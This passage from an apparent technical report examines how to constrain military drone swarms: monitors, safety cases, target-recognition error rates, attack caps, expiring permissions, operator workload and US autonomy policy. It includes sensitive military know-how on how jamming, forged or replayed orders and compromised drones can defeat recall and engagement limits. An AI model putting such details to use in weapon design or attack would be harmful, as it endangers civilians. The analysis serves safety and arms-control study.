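Their example has four spacecraft that listen to GPS satellites. Whenever any of the spacecraft can see a satellite, at least one must be listening to it, with a few time steps of leeway for messages to arrive. In a simulation with real GPS data, the spacecraft covered 93% of visible satellites on average and met the rule 82% of the time. Some breaches are unsurprising, since the spacecraft were balancing coverage against other scientific aims. The monitor was meant to detect breaches and identify the satellites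 involved.

The system also supports rules about a share of the swarm, such as "at least 75% of members have more than 80% battery charge". Another feature lets members outvote a neighbour's report about itself. If one member reports that it is illuminating a target and enough others disagree, the monitor can treat the report as faulty. In a drone swarm, this would help against a single broken sensor but not against a shared software error, because the majority could then be wrong.

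Kempa and colleagues acknowledge that the approach handles missing information poorly. By default, a monitor uses the last value it received. If jamming cuts off five drones just after they report full batteries, the other monitors may keep counting those drones as charged until they crash. Messages can carry an expiry time to prevent this, but the monitor then has to treat the missing drones' charge as unknown, and someone has to decide whether "unknown" counts as a breach.

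Sending messages also limits how quickly a swarm can detect danger. In the outdoor flights with eight drones described earlier, each drone calculated and broadcast a box containing every position and speed it might reach in the next four seconds. If two boxes overlapped, this triggered avoidance. A full check took about half a second, of which broadcasting took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Two drones closing at 20 metres per second would get 10 metres nearer in half a second. The drones could save time by calculating rougher boxes, but these are larger and cause more false alarms.

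A monitor is software, so it can contain errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' code matched its specification, and used random tests to check that it would not crash or use too much memory. Each monitor watched a single drone, so its data did not have to arrive by radio.

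### A safety case for emergent behaviour

Someone has to assemble the proofs, simulations, flights and monitoring plans into a safety case. The Bristol group had already presented a method for this in *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They point out that existing safety standards for robots cover individual machines but not hazards that arise from the group.

AERoS has six stages. Engineers define the swarm and its hazards, set safety requirements, plan the test data, design the behaviour, verify it, and test it in realistic conditions. At the end of each stage, they produce part of the safety case, with a diagram linking each claim to its evidence. If they find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

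Most usefully, it sets requirements for a damaged swarm as well as a healthy one. In the cloakroom, fewer than 10% of robots must be standing still outside the delivery area. If half the robots have motor faults, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. Other requirements cover a complete loss of communication in 10% of the swarm. A military version could set similar limits for a swarm that has lost a third of its drones or most of its radio links.

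Some of the example requirements would be hard to apply. With five robots, "fewer than 10%" means none, because one robot is 20%. Another requirement allows less than one serious collision per day in normal operation, and a rise of less than 0.1% in that rate when some robots lose communication. With so few collisions, no realistic test could measure such a small rise.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had an expert review the requirements and checked nearly all of them in simulation, but they did not work through all six stages for a complete system. They also left out machine learning, though they suggest adding AMLAS, the guidance they based AERoS on, for robots that learn. AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples before deployment. Many of the learned swarm controllers described earlier come from reinforcement learning, so a developer would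 have to adapt both AERoS and AMLAS before using them for such a swarm.

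## Limits on what a swarm may attack

Engineers can enforce a limit on movement in one place, between the controller and the motors, but a limit on force needs several checks because several decisions come between detecting an object on a drone's camera and releasing a weapon.

### From detecting an object to using force

Van Roo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* lists six steps in a simplified version of the US military's targeting process: identify objects of interest, locate them, filter out everything that is not a lawful target, rank the rest, assign them to units, and fire. Most of these steps could include a check.

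| Step | What software can check | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Is the object's label on the permitted list, with enough confidence? | The recogniser |
| Locate | Is the object inside the permitted area, with a margin for error? | Position and camera angle |
| Filter | Is it far enough from hospitals, schools and other protected places? | An up-to-date map |
| Rank | Nothing new, since ranking only orders objects that have already passed | |
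| Assign | Would another attack exceed the limit for this target or for the swarm? | Messages from other drones |
| Fire | Is there a valid approval, is the deadline still ahead, and has no recall arrived? | The clock and the radio link |

The check before firing should repeat the earlier checks, because a vehicle may have left the permitted area or parked beside a hospital since the drone first identified it. The table omits proportionality and other rules that need judgement because there is no agreed way for software to check them.

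The map check is easy to compute, but bad records can easily undermine it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. US doctrine includes an optional procedure, called target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target. It remained unclear whether US Central Command had used it before the attacks on Iran.

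A map can confine a drone even if its recogniser makes mistakes. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target relied on a map drawn by people. But within the permitted area, a limit on the type of target depends on the recogniser.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean half the targets are wrong

Suppose a swarm surveys 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets and 990 are cars, tractors and other things it must not attack. Its recogniser is right 99% of the time on both kinds. On average, it nominates 9.9 of the 10 lawful targets and 1% of the 990 other objects, which is another 9.9, so about half of the nominations are wrong.

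The recogniser's accuracy is the same in every row of the next table. Only the mix of objects changes.

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Lawful objects nominated | Unlawful objects nominated | Share of nominations that are lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

In general, if *p* is the share of lawful targets among the objects, *s* the chance that the recogniser nominates a lawful one, and *f* the chance that it nominates an unlawful one, then the share of nominations that are lawful is

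*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share *p*, known as the base rate, varies by place and day, so laboratory tests of the recogniser cannot measure it. This is a problem for rules like the one that Akay and colleagues describe, which requires 85% precision on known data. If half of the objects in those data were targets, a recogniser with 85% precision there would have a precision of only about 5% where one object in 100 is a target.

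To make 99% of nominations lawful in the example, engineers would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.01%. They could do so by requiring higher confidence before the recogniser nominates anything. The swarm would then miss more lawful targets, but a missed target doesn't break a limit on force. Proving the improvement is harder because, by the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to show the recogniser about 30,000 unlawful objects without a single wrong nomination.

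A person can catch some of the errors. *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) describes a test in Wales in which eight drones picked their own targets and a person gave the go-ahead to strike. With the error rate and the mix in the example, that person would have to reject about half of the targets the drones proposed.

### Recognition in the field

Public figures on battlefield recognition rarely measure how often software mistakes a civilian object for a military one. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI raised the accuracy of strikes by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, from 30–50% to around 80%. That figure counts hits, so it would include a drone that hit a bus after its software mistook the bus for an army truck. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center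 for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reports that recognition range has also grown, from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Range is a poor measure of how often the software identifies objects correctly.

Some objects are much easier to recognise than others. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, because they look so different from anything else a drone is likely to see. But the Russian and Ukrainian armies also rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A recogniser can correctly identify a white van without establishing whether anyone may attack it, and more training pictures of white vans won't help.

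Enemies also change how their vehicles look. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces began painting military vehicles with vivid stripes in 2026 to confuse Ukrainian drones, some of which hunt trucks on roads that civilians also use. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train the drones' recognition software. Developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint.

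A drone that overlooks a striped truck breaks no rule. The retraining is a greater concern for a guarantee, because a recogniser that has learned to accept stranger-looking trucks may also accept more things that are not military trucks. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry says that its system for long-range drones compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. That should help, although the claim covers only what the software compares and includes no error rate.

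Some drones do not recognise types of object. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the guidance on Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones normally follows a moving, high-contrast object after an operator has locked on to it. Such software cannot tell whether a target is an armoured vehicle, so the operator has to apply any order to attack only armoured vehicles.

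Russia has apparently tested a more autonomous version. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station but left it to select the exact target, most likely propane tanks. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. They found no antennas, but they did find code listing the kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The manufacturer Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Journalists saw two other drones from the attacks, but Kramer's article does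 not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

Local air defence officials say that Russia aimed this attack at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. If they are right, better recognition would not have made the attack lawful. A recogniser identifies whatever targets its developers trained it to find, so anyone reviewing an engagement constraint has to examine the target list as well as the error rate.

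CSIS describes an earlier case in which drones may have coordinated. According to a report from May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS suspects that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings but cannot confirm it. Outsiders don't know whether the drones carried any rule against leaving the mission, so they can't tell whether a constraint failed or none existed.

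Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported Ukrainian test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without any human decision. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if all ten drones chose correctly, the test would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 26%.

### When a second drone confirms the target

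One remedy is to require two drones to agree on each target. In the example, the first drone nominates about 10 lawful and 10 unlawful objects. If the second drone is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 9.8 of the lawful objects and 0.1 of the unlawful ones. About 99% of confirmed targets are then lawful, up from about half with one drone.

If the second drone runs the same network and views the objects from nearly the same angle, it repeats the first drone's errors, and all 10 unlawful objects pass. If it repeats only half of those errors, 5 unlawful objects pass, and about a third of confirmed targets are unlawful.

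Drones in a swarm usually share software, so engineers should expect the drones' errors to overlap unless there is evidence otherwise. A different viewing angle, a thermal camera or a separately trained network may reduce the overlap. The second drone should also assign its own label before it receives the first drone's, or the first drone's mistake may influence it.

Testers should measure how often the second drone misjudges objects that the first has misjudged. If the first drone misjudges 1% of unlawful targets, testers would need about 30,000 such targets to collect 300 that it gets wrong. If the second drone got all 300 right, they could claim that it repeats fewer than about 1% of the first drone's mistakes.

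Adding drones can also increase the risk of unlawful attacks. Suppose that ten drones each inspect all 1,000 objects and any one of them may attack based on its own label. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone nominates a given unlawful object is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The swarm would nominate about 95 unlawful objects instead of 10. Independent errors therefore increase the risk when each drone may act alone, although they reduce it when drones must agree. Drones in a decentralised swarm act alone unless its designers add a rule requiring agreement.

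### No more than ten attacks

A commander who cannot rule out recognition errors can at least limit how many attacks those errors could cause, for example with the rule "no more than 10 attacks". Some arms-control proposals would also restrict the number of engagements. Enforcing such a rule doesn't depend on target recognition, but it requires a definition of "attack", since two bombs on one vehicle could count as one attack or two.

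The natural design is a running count. Each drone adds one when it attacks and tells the others, and no drone attacks once the count reaches 10. This can fail even when every radio works. If the count is at 9 and two drones find targets in the same second, both may read 9 and attack, bringing the total to 11. To prevent this, the drones must agree on which one gets the next number before either releases a weapon.

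Drones must exchange messages to agree on how many attacks remain, and jamming can block those messages. Suppose a swarm of 20 drones is limited to 10 attacks and has made 6 when the radio link breaks, splitting it into groups of 12 and 8. If both groups continue, each may make the 4 remaining attacks, bringing the total to as many as 14. If both stop, the swarm stays within its limit but can't use its remaining attacks. Guessing doesn't help, because a group that hears nothing can't tell whether the other drones are attacking, waiting or destroyed.

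Designers can make the choice less severe by letting a group continue only if it has more than half of the original drones. Two groups cannot both have a majority, so if a swarm of 20 splits into groups of 12 and 8, the 12 may continue and the 8 must stop. The cap holds as long as a majority of the original drones recorded each attack before it happened. But once the swarm has lost 10 drones, no group can reach 11, and all the survivors must stop even if their radios work perfectly.

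The other approach is to issue 10 permissions before launch, each good for one attack, and to prevent drones from attacking without one. Software deletes the permission before releasing the weapon. Since nobody can create new permissions during the flight, the swarm can never make more than 10 attacks, whatever happens to the radio link. Like the braking proof, this proof holds for any controller.

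Assigning permissions to individual drones can leave some unused. If 10 of the 20 drones carry one permission each and the enemy shoots down 6 drones at random, the swarm loses 3 permissions on average and can make only about 7 attacks. A drone that finds a lawful target may also have no permission while another drone with no target still has one.

Drones could pass permissions to each other by radio. If the sender deletes its copy before transmitting and the message gets lost, one permission vanishes and the cap still holds. If the sender waits for a reply before deleting, a lost reply can leave two drones with the same permission. A commander might also issue 14 permissions, expecting to lose 4. If the swarm lost none, it could make 14 attacks, so the cap would no longer be proven and would depend on how many drones enemy air defences happened to shoot down.

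The proof also assumes that no drone can copy a permission or recover a used one. A drone that restarts in flight and reloads its original settings could recover a permission it had already used, so the record of use must survive a restart. Loading only 10 weapons onto the whole swarm avoids this problem, though any weapons carried by lost drones are wasted in the same way.

Permissions issued in advance work better for limiting the total number of attacks than for enforcing a limit such as "no more than two attacks on any vehicle", because nobody knows before launch which vehicles the swarm will find. The drones would also have to agree that they are looking at the same vehicle, so the rule would again depend on recognition.

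A cap on the number of attacks does not improve the choice of targets. If half of the nominated targets are unlawful and a swarm limited to 10 attacks picks 10 of them at random, it will attack 5 unlawful targets on average while obeying the cap.

### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force tested preset engagement rules on cooperating weapons in its Golden Horde programme, announced in 2019. The weapons were Small Diameter Bombs, a standard guided bomb, fitted with a radio, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers.

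Mission planners loaded rules of engagement into the bombs before flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the rules set out what the bombs could and could not do, and what should happen if they found no acceptable option. The bombs chose from a "playbook" of approved group behaviours, each available only under conditions that people had defined. The laboratory calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they would attack only targets or groups of targets that a person had selected during planning. When the person selects a group rather than a single target, the software makes the final choice within that group.

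In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using their rules, the bombs classified the jammer as a lower-priority target and jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. But the weapon software had been loaded improperly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* reports.

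Janes, a defence publisher, writes that the system "cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". The test suggests that this is best read as a claim about the software that picks targets. That software apparently followed its rules, but the bombs did not go where it directed them. The result was harmless because planners had chosen a fallback point. A similar loading error could just as well have kept a prohibition from reaching the navigation system. The fallback point deserves as much scrutiny as the targets, because a bomb cannot hover or fly home and has to land somewhere.

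The team corrected the fault and tested the new software in simulations that included the real hardware. On 19 February 2021, four bombs found a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*.

In the last test, on 25 May 2021 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, two F-16s released six bombs. A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. Two bombs then struck one location together and two others hit separate targets, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Such an update lets people correct a plan after release, but it also adds a target that nobody checked before take-off,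 so the bombs' own checks have to cover it.

The three flights, which used 12 bombs in total, are good evidence that weapons can share information and pick from a preset list, but very weak evidence about error rates. The Air Force's accounts don't describe any attempt to make the bombs mistake civilian objects for targets, and the base-rate problem would appear in that kind of test.

The Air Force did not adopt the bombs. It had already cancelled plans to add cooperating decoys, and General Arnold Bunch said in June 2021 that the technology was not moving into a funded acquisition programme for the time being, according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions*. The work moved to a simulation environment called the Colosseum, partly because live tests are expensive. *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (2021) reports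 that the laboratory and its partners opened the Colosseum to competitors that September. By late 2022 Golden Horde was closing down. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a senior official had told a Defense News broadcast that Golden Horde's work would feed into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which develops uncrewed aircraft to fly with crewed fighters. The official hoped that the Colosseum would let engineers design cooperation into future weapons from the start.

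## Human authority when radio links fail

People chose the Golden Horde bombs' targets before take-off, apart from one update in flight. Swarms that fly for hours leave many more decisions until after launch, and a supervisor is supposed to make them or at least be able to block them. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and many states in the treaty talks want "meaningful human control". Neither phrase specifies how many drones one person may supervise, or what the drones should do when the radio link breaks.

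### How many drones one person can supervise

The best-documented attempt to find out was OFFSET, a DARPA programme to support small units fighting in cities. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) describes plans for swarms of 50, then 100, then 250 air and ground robots, with the largest covering about eight city blocks for four to six hours. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, tested their swarms at military training sites built to resemble towns.

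The Raytheon team had up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots for the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. That was fewer than the 250 vehicles that *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) calls daunting to launch from a small area. One "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed the vehicles without steering them. Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* says the commander picked from a list of "plays", like a quarterback in American football. A play might be to survey a building, and software could choose the vehicles for it.

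In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of supervising a swarm alone. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About 3% of the 12,181 usable estimates, taken from two commanders over 12 shifts, showed overload. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

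In the shifts the paper analyses in detail, no commander working alone sent out 100 real vehicles. On the busiest day, 91 were ready and 74 set off in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 only after the team added simulated vehicles, and it counts every vehicle used, whether or not they moved at the same time. Both commanders had helped build the system. The job depended heavily on vision, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual workload figures came from a model of a different task.

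The count of "one person" also leaves out the rest of the crew, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team with five human roles, including separate roles for the commander, the operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health.

OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group of vehicles, but its biggest gap is that it doesn't show that this person can check each attack. The vehicles recognised "hostiles" and "non-combatants" by reading printed tags, similar to QR codes, so the commander hardly ever had to question a label. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors could raise the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were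 poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. If 100 drones each proposed one target every ten minutes, the commander would have six seconds per target on average.

Newer studies in which people keep track of individual drones find much lower limits. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots stayed aware of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more, they mostly reacted to problems as they came up.

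Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers short clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Reported workload tended to stay high when the swarm shrank slightly between clips, and accuracy fell when it grew by eight or more drones. An operator's workload may therefore fall little as drones are lost one or two at a time. However, watching coloured dots is very different from commanding a swarm, and software could report a missing drone automatically.

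A group can be easier to move when people control it less directly. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants herded 25 simulated agents towards a pen. On average, they got 20 in through a helper robot that acted as a shepherd and 10 in by teleoperation. The score counted only arrivals, so it is weak evidence of whether either method could keep an agent out of a forbidden place.

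Workload also tends to rise when something goes wrong, which is when a supervisor matters most. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers showed more signs of stress when the robots lacked a resource and needed directions to find an alternative. The longest overload in OFFSET's last exercise occurred while the radio network was failing and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

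Later in that shift, the team launched the swarm at 13:31 in gusts of 28 miles per hour. The commander's display was not updating, and quadcopters of an older model began to fall. The commander could not issue orders until the data returned, and began recalling the remaining quadcopters of that model at 13:37. The other commander described "flying blind" during a separate failure, when the display lagged at least half a minute behind the vehicles.

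### What each form of control can prevent

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, lists four ways for an operator to control a swarm. The last two columns below are inferences about what the operator could prevent with each, assuming the radio link works.

| Form of control | Example | What the operator can prevent | What can still happen |
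|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a preset behaviour | Switch from "search" to "return" | The group continuing the wrong task | One drone picks a wrong target within the chosen task |
| Change a setting | Increase the distance between drones | Crowding | The new setting has an effect that nobody tested |
| Steer single drones | Take over one drone | An attack by that drone | The other drones attack in the meantime |
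| Alter the drones' surroundings | Add a virtual marker that repels drones | Most drones entering an area | A drone that misses the marker enters |

Verbruggen expects preset behaviours to be the most common form on the battlefield, and OFFSET's plays fit that description. A preset list reflects the designers' intentions more than the operator's, so an operator who needs a behaviour that isn't listed has to improvise. Verbruggen contrasts the US Aegis naval system, whose commanders write specific limits for each mission, with the US Patriot air-defence system, whose crews choose from preset modes.

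Commanders can also control the swarm's overall goal. OFFSET's commanders did this with a mission plan, which they loaded at the start and released in phases. They could hold back a phase, but one of them complained of having no real way to amend the plan's structure when new threats appeared. The plan therefore gave them little say over how the vehicles carried out each phase.

Most of these methods work indirectly. The operator changes something and waits for the group to respond, which can take a while, and the effect depends on timing. Verbruggen warns that repeated orders to regroup can scatter a partly broken-up swarm even further, so an operator sometimes does better to wait. An order to cease fire should not depend on the group's response. It should block each drone's weapon separately and immediately, wherever its neighbours are and whatever the group is doing.

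### Stopping a drone that has lost contact

The Raytheon team's command list included an emergency stop and a return to the launch area, but neither can reach a drone that is behind a building or under jamming. The example order from earlier has the same gap. Its second half,

G(*recall* → G ¬*attack*),

restricts a drone only after a recall signal has reached it. A drone that is out of contact can keep attacking after the commander has recalled the swarm, and the formula is still true.

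Engineers can close the gap by reversing the default, so that the drone needs a fresh permission to attack:

G(*attack* → *fresh*)

Here *fresh* is true if a valid permission has reached the drone in the last 10 seconds. The control station sends a new permission every second, and each one restarts a 10-second countdown on the drone. If it reaches zero, separate software blocks the weapon. To recall the swarm, the operator stops sending permissions. Trains have long used the same idea, with a pedal that applies the brakes if the driver releases it. As with the braking rule, this works with any type of controller that cannot bypass the block or reset the countdown.

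Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and its link breaks just after a permission arrives. It can fly up to 300 metres before it stands down, and it may attack anywhere along the way. If permissions take up to 2 seconds to arrive and the countdown starts on arrival, the drone may remain armed for 12 seconds after the operator stops sending, which is 360 metres. In general, with speed *v*, expiry time *T* and maximum delay *d*, the distance is at most

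*v*(*T* + *d*).

A bomb released in the last second still falls, so anyone who relies on this figure has to add the bomb's own flight.

Engineers must also decide what "stand down" means. A quadcopter can hover briefly, land or fly home. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, and a drone that is itself the weapon may need a safe place to crash, such as the fallback point used for the Golden Horde bombs. Each of these defaults has risks. Fifty drones that fly home at once still have to avoid each other, and an armed drone that lands in a field could later kill whoever finds it.

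### An enemy can use the default

If permission expires without a signal, an enemy can disarm the swarm by jamming the signal. Ordinary gaps in reception have the same effect. The table shows how often a drone would stand down by accident if the station sent one permission per second and half of them got lost, independently of each other.

| Expiry time | Distance flown at 30 m/s | Accidental stand-downs per drone |
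|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 150 m | About 56 an hour |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | About 2 an hour |
| 20 seconds | 600 m | About 1 in 600 hours |

A slightly longer expiry helps greatly if message losses are independent, but a drone that is jammed or behind a building usually loses many messages in a row, so the real benefit would be smaller. OFFSET's vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the base station and regularly lost contact.

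There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Disarm without grounding.** Only the authority to attack has to expire. The drones can keep searching, avoiding each other and reporting what they find, so jamming stops the attacks but not the whole mission.
- **Relay the permission.** A drone in contact can pass permissions to one that isn't. The relayed copy must keep the time at which the operator sent the original, or two isolated drones could renew each other's authority forever.
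- **Narrow the permission and let it last longer.** An operator might allow one attack on one listed target within one square kilometre, valid for ten minutes. A drone flies 18 kilometres in that time at 30 metres per second, so the boundary has to confine it, and the operator cannot call off the attack if the link is down.

The last option makes the swarm more resistant to jamming, but operators lose some ability to recall it. No design avoids this trade-off completely, because a drone with no link cannot tell an operator who wants it to stop from one whose signal an enemy has blocked.

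Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose resistance to jamming, since a weapon that jamming switches off will be hard to sell to an army that wants swarms because jamming affects them less. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), the US company Shield AI designed its Hivemind software for missions under jamming, and the software does not wait for an operator's commands. In a test in Oklahoma, one drone relayed updated tasks to others when jamming interfered with the signal from the ground. The account comes from the company and doesn't describe authority that expires, though the same relay could carry permissions.

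### False orders and compromised drones

An expiring permission is useful only if the enemy cannot forge one. The control station usually protects permissions with a digital signature, a code it computes with a secret key. Each drone carries a public key that can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who captures a drone still cannot sign orders. If the station and drones shared one secret key instead, capturing a single drone could let the enemy command the rest.

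A recording of an old permission still has a valid signature, so each permission also needs a time or serial number that lets drones reject old ones. Signatures and serial numbers or times don't help if the enemy takes over the control station.

A false stop order may also make a mission fail, whereas a false attack order may kill people. It therefore makes sense to accept a stop order from any one of several authorised people but to require two signatures for an attack. However, the more people who can stop the swarm, the more keys an enemy can try to steal to disable it.

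Signatures show who sent a message but not whether its content is true. A drone that an enemy has taken over can sign false reports about its own position or about a target that doesn't exist. It can also send different reports to different neighbours. Computer scientists have studied this since Pease, Shostak and Lamport's work in 1980 on what they later called the Byzantine generals problem. For a group whose messages may arrive late, the standard result is that it can reach a single decision despite *f* bad members only if its size *n* satisfies

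*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A swarm of 20 can cope with up to six bad drones. Those six might not vote, so the swarm must be able to decide with the other 14 votes. Any two groups of 14 share at least eight drones. At most six of those eight are bad, so at least two follow the rules and will not vote for conflicting decisions. The swarm therefore cannot approve two conflicting decisions.

A simple majority is much less safe. The earlier design for capping attacks let a group continue if it contained 11 of the original 20 drones. Two groups of 11 may share only two drones, and if an enemy controls those two, they can support each group separately. Both groups might then use the same remaining attack. The majority rule protects against drones that fall silent, but it can handle only one drone that sends false votes.

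Destroyed drones count toward the same limit as compromised ones. If a swarm of 20 has lost five drones and still needs 14 votes, it can decide if one compromised drone refuses to vote, but not if two do. Under heavy jamming it may not reach a decision at all, which is the right way to fail when the decision is whether to attack.

The limit of six also assumes that the enemy has to take over drones one at a time. If all 20 run the same software, a single security flaw could let the enemy take over all of them. The method guarantees that the drones agree but not that they are right, since they may all use the same recogniser and make the same mistakes.

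Finally, a compromised drone can ignore the vote and attack anyway. To prevent this, the weapon needs a lock on separate hardware that checks the votes and the operator's permission itself, loosely similar to the analog veto circuit that Borghoff and colleagues have simulated. An enemy who takes over the flight software could then still steer the drone or crash it into something, but could not release its weapon without a valid permission.

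## Military testing and approval before fielding

Even a swarm with expiring permissions and a separate weapon lock needs official approval before US forces may use it. The main rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to some news reports, the policy does not ban them.

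### When a swarm counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

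The order "attack only radar vehicles inside area A before 14:00" names a type of vehicle, so a swarm that carries it out on its own is an autonomous weapon system, however small area A is. If an operator approves each vehicle before the swarm attacks it, the swarm is semi-autonomous. This classification does not depend on whether the controller is learned or decentralised.

The word "intended" matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Software that could pick its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if its owner intends operators to pick them in every mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

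Swarms that mix armed and unarmed drones raise another problem, because the directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. If an unarmed scout like the one in the Ukrainian trench attacks chose the targets and officials assessed each aircraft separately, the drone making the most important decision would fall outside the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That approach would suit swarms much better.

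### What the tests have to show

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must give the same confidence that it will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more input from an operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

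The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend a ten-minute attack on one field or a week-long search of a province. A jammed drone cannot request more input, so it is only permitted to stop. The expiring permission described earlier makes it do so.

The directive defines failure more broadly than engineers do in a proof, including failures caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If spoofing pushes a drone across a border, the drone has failed under the directive even if its braking proof is correct. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than as reaching the lowest possible risk, and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

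For swarms, the most important requirement is to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Nobody can list such behaviour in advance, but model checking and simulation are partly meant to find it. The table compares some of the requirements with the evidence that a swarm's developer could offer, and the last column lists the questions that evidence would leave unanswered.

| Requirement | Possible evidence | What remains open |
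|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay within the intended time and area | Boundary proof, expiring permissions | False positions, wrong maps |
| The weapon works against an adaptive enemy | Trials with jamming and decoys | Countermeasures that nobody tried |
| Engineers have analysed emergent behaviour | Model checking, simulations, group flights | Learned controllers in large groups |
| The design accounts for risks to non-targets | Recognition tests, a cap on attacks | The mix of objects in the real area |
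| Somebody monitors the weapon after fielding | Onboard monitors, flight records | Drones that are jammed or destroyed |

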